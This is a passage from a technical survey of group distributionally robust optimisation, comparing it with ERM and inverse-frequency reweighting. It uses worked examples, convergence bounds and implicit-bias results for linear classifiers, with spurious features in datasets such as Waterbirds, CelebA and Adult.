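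The original features cause the error. Adding x² as a feature makes the rule linear (positive when x² > 1), and ERM and group DRO both reach zero error.

Wen and colleagues observed a similar effect on real data. They compared ERM with a solution robust to an adversary that could raise the weight of neighbourhoods in the input space, using eight classification and two regression datasets. With linear models, the worst-case losses differed significantly on only two datasets, one on liver disorders and one on car fuel consumption. Neither difference remained significant when they replaced the linear model with a more flexible one based on Gaussian kernels. But the result depends on the adversary's strength, which they set at a medium level. They note that a strong enough adversary would find a weakness in the linear model on every dataset, because no model of real data is exactly correct.

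A group's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss that any classifier in the class reaches on that group. Suppose one classifier is nearly optimal for every group, with a regret of at most ε in each. ERM minimises average regret as well as average loss, because the two differ only by a constant, so its average regret is also at most ε. Regrets are never negative, so ERM's regret on a group with share p_g is at most ε/p_g. ERM's worst-group loss therefore exceeds group DRO's by at most ε/p_g, where g is the group with the highest loss under ERM.

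Even when a straight line stays close to the true curve everywhere, ERM need not choose it. For a group that makes up 1% of the data, the bound permits a regret of up to 100ε. This qualifies Wen and colleagues' argument that reweighting helps little when such a line exists.

### Groups defined partly by the label

The guarantee for a correct model also fails when the label helps to define the groups, as in Waterbirds and CelebA. Every example in such a group has the same label, so the relationship between input and label cannot be the same in all groups. For example, the loss on a group labelled +1 is lowest when the classifier predicts +1 for every input.

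The two-feature model shows the consequence most clearly if the classifier also receives the attribute a itself, without noise. The log-odds of a positive label are then exactly

2 m_c x_c + a log(p/(1 − p)),

which is a linear function of the features. With infinite data, ERM under the logistic loss finds this rule, and no classifier of any kind has a lower average error. For m_c = 1 and p = 0.95, its error is 0.7% on the majority and 68% on the minority. The symmetry argument for group DRO still applies. It gives the attribute no weight and has an error of 15.9% in every group.

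The conflict disappears if a designer divides the same population by the attribute alone. The groups a = +1 and a = −1 share the rule above, and ERM's error is 4.0% in both, so the gap is zero. With the data and the ERM classifier unchanged, most of the mistakes still fall on a twentieth of the population, but this is visible only when the groups are defined by both attribute and label.

Under the logistic loss, two groups with opposite labels cannot share an optimum. Raising the offset b lowers the loss of a group labelled +1 and raises that of a group labelled −1, so neither group's loss has a zero gradient anywhere. By the two-group condition, the gap is therefore zero only if the two groups' losses are equal.

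The same reasoning extends to any number of subclasses when both labels occur. If only subclasses with one label have the highest loss, a small change in b lowers the maximum, so a group DRO solution must have at least one subclass of each label tied for the highest loss. A linear ERM classifier for CelebA whose highest loss is on blond men alone therefore cannot be optimal for group DRO. But a tie between labels does not guarantee a zero gap. In the two-feature model, the two minority groups always tie under ERM, and the gap can still be large.

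### Two groups and one threshold

Groups can also conflict because the same measurement means something different in each. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) gives the example of predicting college performance from an admissions test. Students in the majority have tutors, take the test several times and report only their best score, while students in the minority do not, so the same score is not equivalent across the two groups. A classifier that does not take the group as an input and cannot fit both groups will fit the majority, because the majority counts for more in the overall error.

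A one-dimensional version makes the effect exact. In both groups x is uniform on [−2, 2]. The label is positive above 0 in group A and above 1 in group B, and the classifier predicts positive above a single threshold t. For t between 0 and 1, it is wrong on the members of A between 0 and t and on the members of B between t and 1. The errors are

A: t/4    B: (1 − t)/4

Raising t increases A's error rate as fast as it lowers B's. If A makes up more than half of the data, whether 51% or 99%, the average error is lowest at t = 0, where A has no errors and B has an error rate of 25%. Group DRO sets t = 1/2, which gives both groups an error rate of 12.5%.

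ERM's worst-group error is twice that of group DRO. The upper bound on this ratio, 1/p_B, approaches 2 as B's share approaches one half, so the bound cannot be tightened. When A is 90% of the data, group DRO halves B's error but raises the average error from 2.5% to 12.5%.

Under the squared loss, ERM's threshold varies continuously with the group sizes instead of jumping at one half. Group DRO again sets the threshold at 0.5.

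| Group B's share | ERM threshold, squared loss | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07 | 1.7% | 23.3% |
| 50% | 0.38 | 9.5% | 15.5% |
| 63.2% | 0.50 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The two squared losses are equal only in the last row. Equal group sizes do not guarantee this, because one group's data can influence the fit more than the other's.

Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, identify another source of unequal influence in linear regression. If the groups have different true coefficients, the shared coefficients that minimise average loss weight each group by its share and by the second moments of its features. Suppose there is one feature, with a mean square of 1 in group A and 4 in group B, and the groups are equal in size with equally noisy outcomes. ERM's coefficient then lies four fifths of the way from A's true coefficient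 to B's. If the true coefficients differ by Δ, ERM's coefficient adds 0.64Δ² to A's loss and 0.16Δ² to B's, while group DRO's adds about 0.44Δ² to each.

*Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a classification simulation that combined two data sources and varied the first source's share from 10% to 90%. ERM's worst-case loss was sensitive to the sources' relative sizes, while group DRO's remained stable.

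### Adding group membership as a feature

The threshold conflict disappears if the classifier also takes group membership as an input z, equal to 1 for members of B and 0 for members of A. The score x − z has its boundary at x = 0 for A and at x = 1 for B, so one linear classifier labels both groups without error. ERM and group DRO then both reach a worst-group error of zero.

Adding group membership z alone changes only the classifier's offset. If the groups also need different weights on x, the product zx must be a feature too. With z and its products with every other feature, a linear classifier is equivalent to a separate linear classifier for each group. ERM can then minimise each group's part of the average loss independently, so each group's loss reaches its minimum. Under the squared loss in the threshold example, with B at 10% of the data, adding z reduces the gap in loss between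 the groups from 0.20 to 0.04, and adding zx removes the rest.

Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, prove a corresponding result for decision rules of any form. When the inputs reveal the group, the rule with the lowest average error also gives each group its lowest possible error. The product features allow a linear classifier to match that rule.

Often, however, the classifier cannot use group membership, sometimes because the law forbids it. Fallah and colleagues explain that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from considering race, sex and other protected attributes, and that the common interpretation also rules out separate models for different groups. In hiring, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act discourages group-specific models. In other applications, annotators record the groups for the training data but not for new examples.

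When the groups depend on the label, the classifier cannot use group membership as an input, because knowing that an image belongs to the group "waterbird on land" would reveal its label. The classifier could receive only the attribute, here the background. In the two-feature model, ERM had a minority error of 68% even with the exact attribute as an input.

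## Group DRO as average-loss training with different weights

When groups need different classifiers and group membership is unavailable at prediction time, a single linear classifier has to trade one group's loss against another's. ERM weights the groups by size. Group DRO minimises the largest group loss, but for convex losses its solution also minimises some weighted average of the group losses. These weights depend on the data, the loss and the set of classifiers, and are usually unknown before training.

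### A game between a learner and an opponent

Let q_g be non-negative group weights that sum to one, and let

L(w, q) = Σ_g q_g R_g(w).

Suppose a learner chooses w to make L small and an opponent chooses q to make it large. If the learner moves first, the opponent puts all the weight on the worst group, so the learner's problem is group DRO. Let V be the lowest worst-group loss the learner can reach.

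If the opponent moves first, the learner sees q before choosing w. Moving second can only help the learner, so the lowest weighted loss, min over w of L(w, q), is at most V for every q. For convex losses, this minimum equals V for some weights q*. These weights give the hardest mixture of the groups, the one on which the best classifier's average loss is highest.

Sagawa and colleagues use this fact to prove their Proposition 1, which states that a group DRO solution also minimises the expected loss under some mixture of the group distributions. The proposition requires the loss on every example to be continuous and convex in w. It also requires the set of classifiers and the set of mixtures to be convex and compact, which here means closed and bounded. The set of mixtures is always convex and compact when there are finitely many groups. A linear classifier with the logistic or squared loss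 meets the other requirements if the designer caps the size of its weights.

The rest of the proof is a chain of inequalities. Let w* be a group DRO solution. Then

V = min_w L(w, q*) ≤ L(w*, q*) ≤ max_g R_g(w*) = V.

Both ends equal V, so every inequality is an equality. The first equality means that w* minimises the average loss with weights q*. The second means that a weighted average of the group losses equals the largest of them, so every group with positive weight must have the largest loss.

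The pair (w*, q*) is called a saddle point, because neither player can gain by changing their choice alone.

Training with the weights q* may still produce a different classifier from group DRO, because the weighted loss can have several minimisers. In the earlier example with one threshold t, the errors were t/4 for group A and (1 − t)/4 for group B when t was between 0 and 1. With equal weights, the average is 12.5% at every such t. Group DRO chooses t = 1/2, but t = 0 also minimises the weighted error and has a worst-group error of 25%. This cannot happen when the weighted loss is strictly convex, because it then has at most one minimiser.

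### Losses that are not convex

If the loss is not convex, there may be no weights for which minimising the weighted average loss gives the group DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two equally common data points and one parameter between 0 and 1. The group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while minimising the weighted average loss gives a worst-case loss of 1.0 for any choice of weights.

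In *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, Słowik and Bottou (2022) give an example with a single parameter w, where the two group losses are tanh(1 + w) and tanh(1 − w), apart from a tiny quadratic term. The larger of the two losses is minimised at w = 0, where both are 0.76. Only equal weights give the weighted average zero slope at w = 0, but that point is then a local maximum of the average. Moving to w = 1 lowers the average from 0.76 to 0.48 and raises the larger loss to 0.96.

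Słowik and Bottou prove the weaker result that, at any local minimum of the group DRO objective with differentiable losses, some weighted average of the group gradients is zero. If no such average were zero, the set of all weighted averages would be a closed convex set that excludes the origin. Some direction would then lower every group's loss, so the point could not be a local minimum. The tanh example is consistent with the theorem because the gradient can be zero at a maximum as well as at a minimum.

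The converse does not require convexity. If a classifier minimises some weighted average of the group losses, and every group with positive weight ties for the highest loss, then it solves group DRO, by the same argument as for ERM with equal group losses. This condition can therefore be used to check a candidate even when the loss is the error rate, which is not convex.

### Why equal weights miss the worst group

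Reweighting usually multiplies each example's loss by the inverse of its group's frequency, so every group has the same total weight. In the two-feature model, these weights are optimal by symmetry, so reweighting and group DRO give the same classifier, but the symmetry no longer holds when some groups are harder than others.

Consider one feature x and two groups, one for each label. The narrow group has label −1, mean −2 and standard deviation 1. The wide group has label +1, mean +2 and standard deviation 3. Both follow normal distributions, and the classifier predicts +1 above a threshold t. The errors are

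narrow: 1 − Φ(t + 2)
wide: Φ((t − 2)/3).

The weighted error is lowest where the two weighted densities cross, provided that this point also beats giving everyone the same label.

| Weight on wide group | Best threshold | Narrow error | Wide error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.18 | 1.5% | 27.2% | 7.9% |
| 50% | −0.33 | 4.7% | 21.9% | 13.3% |
| 75% | −1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
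| 90% | none (always predict +1) | 100% | 0% | 10.0% |

With equal weights, the wide group's error is 21.9%. The two groups' errors are equal when t + 2 = (2 − t)/3, which gives t = −1 and an error of Φ(−1) = 15.9% in both groups. At this threshold the wide group's density is a third of the narrow group's, so its weight must be three times as large for the weighted densities to be equal. The optimal weights are therefore 1/4 for the narrow group and 3/4 for the wide group. The error rate is not convex, but t = −1 minimises the weighted error and gives both groups the same error, so by the check above it is the group DRO solution.

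The optimal weights depend on how difficult each group is, not on how many examples it has, although ERM gives rare groups less weight. Suppose the wide group makes up 75% of the data. ERM then uses the optimal weights and reaches the lowest possible worst-group error, 15.9%. Reweighting by inverse frequency moves weight to the rare narrow group, which is easier, and raises the worst-group error to 21.9%.

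The weights also depend on the loss. With the squared loss and a score of vx + b, the two group losses are

narrow: (1 − 2v + b)² + v²
wide: (1 − 2v − b)² + 9v².

Equal weights put the threshold at 0 and give the two groups losses of 0.36 and 0.75. Group DRO uses weights of 0.39 and 0.61, which move the threshold to −0.65 and bring both losses to 0.58. The error rates are 8.9% and 18.8%, because group DRO equalises losses rather than error rates, but the higher one is still below the 25.2% at threshold 0.

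Sagawa and colleagues compared the three methods on neural networks, using Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are a spurious feature for contradiction. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Dataset | ERM | Inverse-frequency weights | Group DRO |
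|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On MultiNLI, reweighting did slightly worse than ERM. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that it overemphasised the rare group to the detriment of the others, which fits the argument about difficulty. Group DRO's lead on Waterbirds is weaker evidence, because their search for the best group DRO model included an extra correction for small groups. In a related experiment, that correction alone raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. These networks are also not convex in their parameters, so fixed weights might fail for reasons that do not apply to linear classifiers.

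The optimal weights are no easier to find than the group DRO solution, because they are the opponent's solution to the same game and finding them requires solving that game.

### No single balanced dataset

Weighting groups is equivalent to changing their proportions in the training data, so for convex losses there is always a dataset on which ordinary ERM finds a group DRO solution, apart from ties between minimisers. Słowik and Bottou warn against concluding that one "unbiased" dataset would remove the need for group DRO. The right proportions depend on the loss, the groups and how much loss the designer will accept in each group.

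To make the last of these explicit, they subtract an allowance r_g from each group's loss:

min over w of max over g of (R_g(w) − r_g).

Standard group DRO sets all the allowances to the same value. Suppose instead that each allowance equals the group's loss under ERM. The ERM classifier then has a worst value of zero. No classifier can have a worst value below zero, because it would have a lower loss than ERM in every group and therefore a lower average loss, which ERM already minimises. ERM thus solves a group DRO problem with its own losses as the allowances. Słowik and Bottou prove more generally that any minimiser of a weighted average solves a problem of this kind.

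Allowances matter most when one group is unavoidably hard. If a bad camera took one group's pictures, standard group DRO may accept large losses on other groups for a small improvement on those pictures. Słowik and Bottou recommend first training a separate model on each group to find the lowest loss achievable on it. If that loss is unacceptable for some group, the designer should collect better data or change the model. Otherwise, these losses become the allowances, and the method minimises the largest regret of any group, where regret is the group's loss minus its allowance.

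This recipe changes nothing when the groups are subclasses, because a model trained on one subclass alone can predict that subclass's label for every input. The allowances are therefore all practically zero, even if one subclass closely resembles the other class. The recipe is useful for groups that contain both labels, such as hospitals or demographic groups.

Their example has a majority and a minority that each contain both classes. The model is a linear support vector machine, which uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m). ERM correctly classifies 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority, while group DRO correctly classifies 83% and 82%. The designer decides, by setting the allowances, whether a 24-point gain in accuracy for the minority justifies a 14-point drop for the majority.

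### Learning the weights during training

Sagawa and colleagues find the classifier and the weights together. Their algorithm keeps a current w and a current q. In each round it

1. draws a group at random, with equal probability for each, and then an example from that group;
2. multiplies the group's weight by e^(ηℓ), where ℓ is the example's loss and η a step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to one;
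3. takes a gradient step on w, with the example's gradient multiplied by the group's new weight.

Groups with high losses gain weight, and examples from heavily weighted groups move the classifier further. Oren and colleagues had earlier picked the group with the worst average loss in each round, but Sagawa and colleagues found this unstable in some settings. They instead update the weights gradually, and training takes less than 5% longer than with ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

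This numerical example applies the updates to the narrow and wide groups, using each group's exact squared loss in every round to remove the randomness. It starts from v = b = 0 and equal weights, with a step size of 1 for q and 0.05 for v and b.

| Round | Narrow loss | Wide loss | New weight on wide group | New v | New b | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
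| 2 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.207 | 0.010 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.194 | 0.027 | −0.14 |

In round 1 the losses are equal, so the weights stay the same and the gradient step only increases v. In round 2 the weights become proportional to 0.5·e^0.40 = 0.746 and 0.5·e^0.72 = 1.027, or 0.42 and 0.58 after rescaling. The derivatives with respect to v and b are −2.0 and 1.2 for the narrow group, and 1.2 and −1.2 for the wide group. Their weighted averages are −0.146 and −0.190, so v rises by 0.007 and b by 0.010. The threshold starts to move left, towards the group DRO solution at −0.65.

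By round 3 the wide group's weight is above its final value of 0.61, and it will keep rising as long as that group has the higher loss. Such overshooting is typical of games, and in some games the two players' choices cycle around the solution without converging. The convergence guarantee therefore applies to the average of w over all rounds.

The two-player analysis in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) shows most clearly why averaging works. Let w̄ and q̄ be the averages of w_t and q_t after T rounds, and let A be the average of L(w_t, q_t) over those rounds.

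- By convexity, each group's loss at w̄ is at most its average loss over the rounds. The multiplicative updates ensure that no fixed choice of q would have given the opponent much more than A, so the worst-group loss of w̄ is at most A plus a small term.
- The gradient steps ensure that no fixed w would have given the learner much less than A, so A is at most min_w L(w, q̄) plus another small term.
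- That minimum is at most V, whatever q̄ is.

The worst-group loss of w̄ is therefore at most V plus the two small terms. Both terms shrink in proportion to 1/√T, so halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many rounds.

For m groups, Sagawa and colleagues bound the expected excess over V by

2m √(10(B_w² B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m)/T),

where B_w, B_∇ and B_ℓ are upper limits on the size of the weights, the gradient and the loss. The loss must be convex and non-negative. With four groups and all three limits equal to 1, an excess of 0.1 requires about 153,000 rounds. This is a worst-case guarantee, and many problems need far fewer.

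### Fewer examples for the same accuracy

The factor m in the bound comes from drawing one group at a time. The analysis multiplies the drawn group's loss and gradient by m so that they represent all m groups on average, which makes both much noisier. Zhang and colleagues instead draw one example from every group in each round. The excess then shrinks in proportion to √(log m / T), and the number of examples needed for an excess of ε falls from the order of m² log m / ε² to m log m / ε². With four groups and all constants again set to 1, an excess of 0.1 takes about 38,000 examples instead of 153,000. Zhang and colleagues cite a lower bound of order m/ε², so no method can do much better in the worst case.

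Zhang and colleagues also reach the same count with one example per round. They draw the group according to the current weights q, so groups with high losses come up more often and the gradient for w doesn't need to be multiplied by the group's weight. The opponent sees only the drawn group's loss, as in the multi-armed bandit problem, where a gambler sees the payout of only the slot machine just played. They therefore update q with a bandit method that introduces a slight bias but has much less noise. They report that two earlier proofs of similar results wrongly treated the players' choices as independent of the examples already drawn.

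All these counts assume an unlimited supply of fresh examples from every group. A designer with a fixed training set can only minimise the worst-group training loss. *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) presents ALEG, an algorithm that uses the fixed set to reduce noise. ALEG occasionally computes the exact gradient over all the data at a reference point. In between, it uses random examples only to estimate how the gradient has changed since then. The total computation is of order m√(n̄ log m)/ε, where n̄ is the average group size. Because ε is no longer squared, ALEG needs less computation than the earlier methods when the designer wants high accuracy, roughly when ε is below √(log m / n̄).

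Yu and colleagues tested ALEG on linear models. In a synthetic problem with 25 groups and 1,024 features, each group had its own true boundary and one label in ten was wrong, so no linear classifier could fit every group. They also used CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 classes of 500 training images each, and treated each class as a group. By the formula, the break-even accuracy for CIFAR-100 is about 0.1, ignoring constants. On both datasets, ALEG lowered the worst-group loss in fewer gradient evaluations than three other algorithms, on both training and test data.

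The CIFAR-100 classes are equal in size, so inverse-frequency weighting is the same as no weighting. Any change that group DRO makes there comes entirely from differences in difficulty.

Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, argue that such methods suit neural networks poorly, partly because randomly altering the training images means the dataset is no longer fixed. Their optimiser, ALSO, uses the adaptive steps common in deep learning and penalises the opponent for moving far from chosen starting weights. If the penalty has strength λ, the opponent's best weights are proportional to the starting weights times e^(loss/λ). A very large λ leaves the starting weights almost unchanged, and a very small one puts almost all the weight on the worst group. With losses of 0.40 and 0.72 and equal starting weights,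 λ = 1 gives the second group a weight of 0.58, and λ = 0.1 gives it 0.96.

Their objective also differs from group DRO in comparing the groups' total losses rather than their average losses. Equal weights then reproduce ERM, but a rare group must have a much higher average loss before it receives any weight. For the convex case with penalties on both players, Feoktistov and colleagues prove that a version using exact gradients reduces the error by at least a constant factor in each round. This is much faster than 1/√T, but the method converges to the solution of the penalised problem.

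### Where the weight goes in census data

Many problems have only a few groups near the maximum loss, and an algorithm wastes examples if it keeps sampling the rest. In *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán study problems in which, for every classifier, at most β groups have losses that exceed all the others by a margin λ. Their algorithm first estimates which groups these are and then samples only from them. When the target error ε is small, the main term in the number of examples needed grows with β rather than the total number of groups.

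They tested it on the Adult census data, which covers 48,842 people. The task is to predict whether a person's annual income exceeds $50,000, using five features that include age and years of education. They trained a linear classifier with the hinge loss on ten groups defined by race and gender. The largest group, white men, has 28,736 people, and the smallest, women recorded as "Other", has 156.

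More than 60% of the examples the algorithm drew came from the 186 women recorded as American Indian or Eskimo, the group with the highest loss at the solution. Inverse-frequency weights would have given each of the ten groups 10%. Another group of women is almost the same size, so size cannot explain why this one received most of the weight.

Concentrating on the hard groups also reduced the number of draws needed. The estimation step made the new algorithm slower at first, but it brought the worst-group loss to within 0.00004 of the optimum in fewer than 400,000 draws. The method of Zhang and colleagues had difficulty getting that close after nearly a million. Both algorithms drew repeatedly from the same fixed dataset, so over a million rounds each of the 186 women was drawn more than 3,000 times on average. The experiment therefore measures how quickly the algorithms minimise the loss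 on those women, not how well the classifier would do on new members of the group.

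## Why the two objectives coincide on separable training data

The classifier for the census data had far fewer features than people to fit, so a low loss for one group could mean a higher loss for another. This conflict disappears when there are at least as many features as training examples and the examples' feature vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The equations w·x_i = y_i then have a solution whatever the labels are. That solution labels every training example correctly, so the data are separable, and it has zero squared loss in every group. (From here on, the offset is the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1.)

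The logistic loss never reaches zero, but multiplying a separating classifier's parameters by a large enough number brings every example's loss as close to zero as desired. By the earlier limit on the gap, the worst-group loss goes to zero whenever the average loss does.

Both objectives therefore have the same lowest value, and many classifiers reach or approach it. These classifiers assign the same labels to the training data but can label new examples differently. Which one is learned depends on the training procedure, whose tendency to arrive at a particular classifier is called its implicit bias.

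### Gradient descent and the max-margin classifier

Scaling w up or down does not change any prediction, so only its direction matters. For w of length 1, the margin of the classifier is the smallest value of y_i(w·x_i) over the training set, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. The max-margin classifier is the direction with the largest margin.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss tends to this direction from any starting point if the step size is small enough. After t steps,

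w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ points in the max-margin direction and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The length of w grows without limit, while its direction settles.

The logistic loss and its slope shrink like e^(−m) for large m. Suppose two examples lie at distances 1 and 1.5 from the boundary. When w has length 10, their values of m are 10 and 15, so the nearer example has e⁵ ≈ 148 times as much weight in the gradient. At length 20 the factor is about 22,000. Eventually only the nearest examples, called support vectors, influence the direction of w, and w becomes a weighted sum of their feature vectors in which each coefficient has the same sign as the example's label. This condition characterises the max-margin classifier.

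The result is specific to gradient descent. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, also reached zero training error but converged to a different direction. Comparisons between ERM and group DRO on separable data therefore need to use the same optimiser for both.

### Fixed weights on the examples

Reweighting multiplies an example's loss by a constant q. For large m the loss is close to e^(−m), and

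q e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log q)).

A weight of 100 thus has the same effect as reducing m by log 100 = 4.6. That is a large change when m is 5 and a negligible one when m is 500. Since m grows without limit on separable data, the weight eventually stops mattering.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, first observed that the effect of importance weights fades in neural networks trained without regularisation. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that for linear classifiers on separable data, any fixed weights between two positive bounds lead to the same max-margin direction as equal weights. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a short argument for whole-number weights: giving an example a weight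 of 5 is the same as including five copies of it, and copies do not change which boundary is farthest from its nearest example.

This result depends on the training data being separable. Xu and colleagues show that when no linear classifier fits all the data, the weights affect the solution because they determine its component in the space spanned by the examples that cannot be separated. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) therefore studies the best choice of weights for data that are not separable and have fewer features than examples.

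### Weights that change during training

The result for fixed weights does not cover group DRO, because group DRO raises the weights of high-loss groups during training. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to any method that takes gradient steps on a weighted average of the losses, even if the weights change at every step. It proves two results for the logistic loss and linearly independent feature vectors.

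- If no example's weight approaches zero, the training loss goes to zero and the direction of w converges, then the limit is the max-margin direction.
- If every example's weight converges to a positive number and the step size is small enough, then the training loss does go to zero and the direction does converge.

Whether group DRO meets these conditions depends on the losses. In the algorithm described earlier, each round multiplies a group's weight by e^(ηℓ). If the weights start equal and every group's weight is updated in every round, the ratio of two groups' weights is e^(ηΔ), where Δ is the cumulative difference between their losses. The weights settle only if Δ does. Zhai and colleagues assume that Δ settles and check this assumption in an experiment. A variant that puts all the weight on the current worst group in each round does not satisfy the assumption.

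The group DRO objective itself leads to the same classifier without any assumption about weights. Let γ be the largest possible margin, and allow only classifiers of length at most R. The max-margin classifier scaled to length R has m ≥ Rγ on every example, so its worst-group loss is at most e^(−Rγ). Any direction with a smaller positive margin γ′ has an example with m at most Rγ′. In a group of n_g examples, that one example contributes at least e^(−Rγ′)/(2n_g) to the group's average loss. The second classifier's worst-group loss is therefore at least

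e^(R(γ − γ′)) / (2n_g)

times that of the first, and this ratio grows without limit as R increases. With γ = 1, γ′ = 0.9 and a group of 1,000 examples, it is 11 at R = 100 and about 240,000 at R = 200. The best classifier for the worst group must therefore approach the max-margin direction. The same argument applies to ERM, with the size of the whole training set in place of n_g.

### A proof for the squared loss

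Under the squared loss the proof is short and the training weights may change in almost any way. With weights q_i(t) at step t, gradient descent updates the classifier by

w(t+1) = w(t) − η Σ_i q_i(t) (w(t)·x_i − y_i) x_i,

where η absorbs a constant factor. Each update is a weighted sum of the feature vectors x_i. However the weights change, w(t) − w(0) therefore remains in the span of the examples, the set of all such sums.

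Only one classifier that can be reached in this way fits every label exactly. Suppose u and v both do. Their difference u − v lies in the span, because u − w(0) and v − w(0) do. It is also orthogonal to every x_i, since u·x_i = y_i = v·x_i. A vector in the span that is orthogonal to every x_i is orthogonal to itself, so u − v = 0. ERM, reweighting and group DRO therefore all converge to this classifier if they start from the same point and the training loss goes to zero. If w(0) = 0, it is the shortest w that fits the data.

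For example, let x_1 = (1, 1, 0) and x_2 = (1, −1, 1), both labelled +1. These vectors are orthogonal, so at each step the error w·x_i − 1 shrinks by the factor 1 − ηq_i|x_i|², where |x_1|² = 2 and |x_2|² = 3. With η = 0.4 and weights q_1 = 0.9 and q_2 = 0.1, the second error takes 37 steps to fall below 1% of its initial value. With equal weights, it takes 6. Starting from zero, both runs converge to w = (5/6, 1/6, 1/3), so the weights change how quickly the classifier fits each example but not the final classifier.

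Zhai and colleagues checked the result on six images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Five images showed a 0 and one showed a 1, and the linear model had 784 weights. ERM, reweighting and group DRO all reached zero training loss, and the distances between their weight vectors shrank to zero. All three vectors ended with a length of about 0.63. The weights that group DRO applied to the losses settled at positive values, as the theory assumes. This small experiment illustrates the theorem but does not measure errors on new examples.

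### How noise features make memorisation possible

The shared classifier fits the training data perfectly in every group, yet it can misclassify most new members of a rare group. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) explains this with a model that adds N noise features to the earlier two-feature model. The core feature has mean y and variance σ_core², and the spurious feature has mean a and variance σ_spu². Each noise feature has mean 0 and variance σ_noise²/N, so the noise part of every example has a squared length of about σ_noise², however large N is.

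When N is much larger than the number of examples, the noise parts of different examples are nearly orthogonal. Adding a multiple of one example's noise part to w then changes that example's score and leaves practically all other scores unchanged, including those of new examples. The classifier can therefore memorise an example, fitting its label without learning anything that applies to other examples.

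Memorising makes w longer. The max-margin classifier has the same direction as the shortest w with m_i ≥ 1 on every training example. Suppose that the core and spurious features alone give example i a value of m_i. If m_i is below 1, the noise weights must supply the remaining 1 − m_i, which adds (1 − m_i)²/σ_noise² to the squared length. With noise parts exactly at right angles, the total is

|w|² = w_c² + w_s² + (1/σ_noise²) Σ_i max(0, 1 − m_i)².

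The sum is the squared hinge loss over the training set, with equal weight on every example. When the training set is large, the first two terms are negligible, so the max-margin classifier has nearly the same core and spurious weights as ERM with the squared hinge loss and no noise features. Reweighting and group DRO also produce the max-margin classifier, so a rare group has as little influence on them as on ERM.

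In the earlier example with m_c = 1, m_s = 2 and a majority share of 95%, minimising this loss gives w_s/w_c = 0.70 and a minority error of 63%. Adding many noise features thus raises group DRO's worst-group error from 15.9% to 63%, while its training error falls to zero.

The first two terms matter when the training set is small. A feature recorded on a larger scale needs a smaller weight and so adds less to the length of w. This is why scaling up the spurious feature could harm the minority in the simulations of Holstege and colleagues.

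### Comparing two ways to separate the data

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues compare a separator that ignores the core feature with one that ignores the spurious feature. If the spurious feature has little noise, a separator that ignores the core feature can fit the majority easily and memorise only the minority. They prove that some separator of this kind has a squared norm of at most a constant plus a multiple of n_min/σ_noise², where n_min is the number of minority examples. If the core feature is noisy, a separator that ignores the spurious feature must memorise a constant fraction of all n examples, and its squared norm is at least a multiple of n/σ_noise². When the minority is small enough, the separator that ignores the core feature has the smaller norm.

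The table shows the smallest squared length of each kind of separator, approximated using the formula above for 3,000 examples with σ_core = σ_noise = 1 and no noise in the spurious feature.

| Majority share | Spurious feature only | Core feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 1,390 |
| 80% | 1,920 | 1,390 |
| 90% | 1,080 | 1,390 |
| 95% | 570 | 1,390 |

Using the spurious feature requires a smaller weight norm than using the core feature when the majority share exceeds about 87%. Halving the standard deviation of the noise in the core feature reduces the last column from 1,390 to about 220, which is lower than every value in the middle column. The max-margin classifier can use both features, so in practice it shifts gradually from one towards the other.

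Their main theorem covers all separators. It assumes that

- the majority share is at least 1 − 1/2001, or about 99.95%;
- there are at least 100 minority examples;
- σ_core² ≥ 1;
- σ_spu² ≤ 1/(16 log(100 n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples;
- σ_noise² ≤ n_maj/600².

If N is large enough, the max-margin classifier then has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability, under either ERM or reweighting. With the same majority share, σ_core² = 1 and a noise-free spurious feature, but no noise features, reweighting has a worst-group error below 1/4 in the limit of infinite data. The symmetry argument from the two-feature model gives an error of 15.9%.

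These conditions are extreme. With 100 minority examples, the theorem requires about 200,000 majority examples and a spurious feature with a standard deviation of at most 0.06. The theorem proves that the failure can happen, but experiments are needed to determine whether it happens in less extreme data.

### The simulation and Waterbirds

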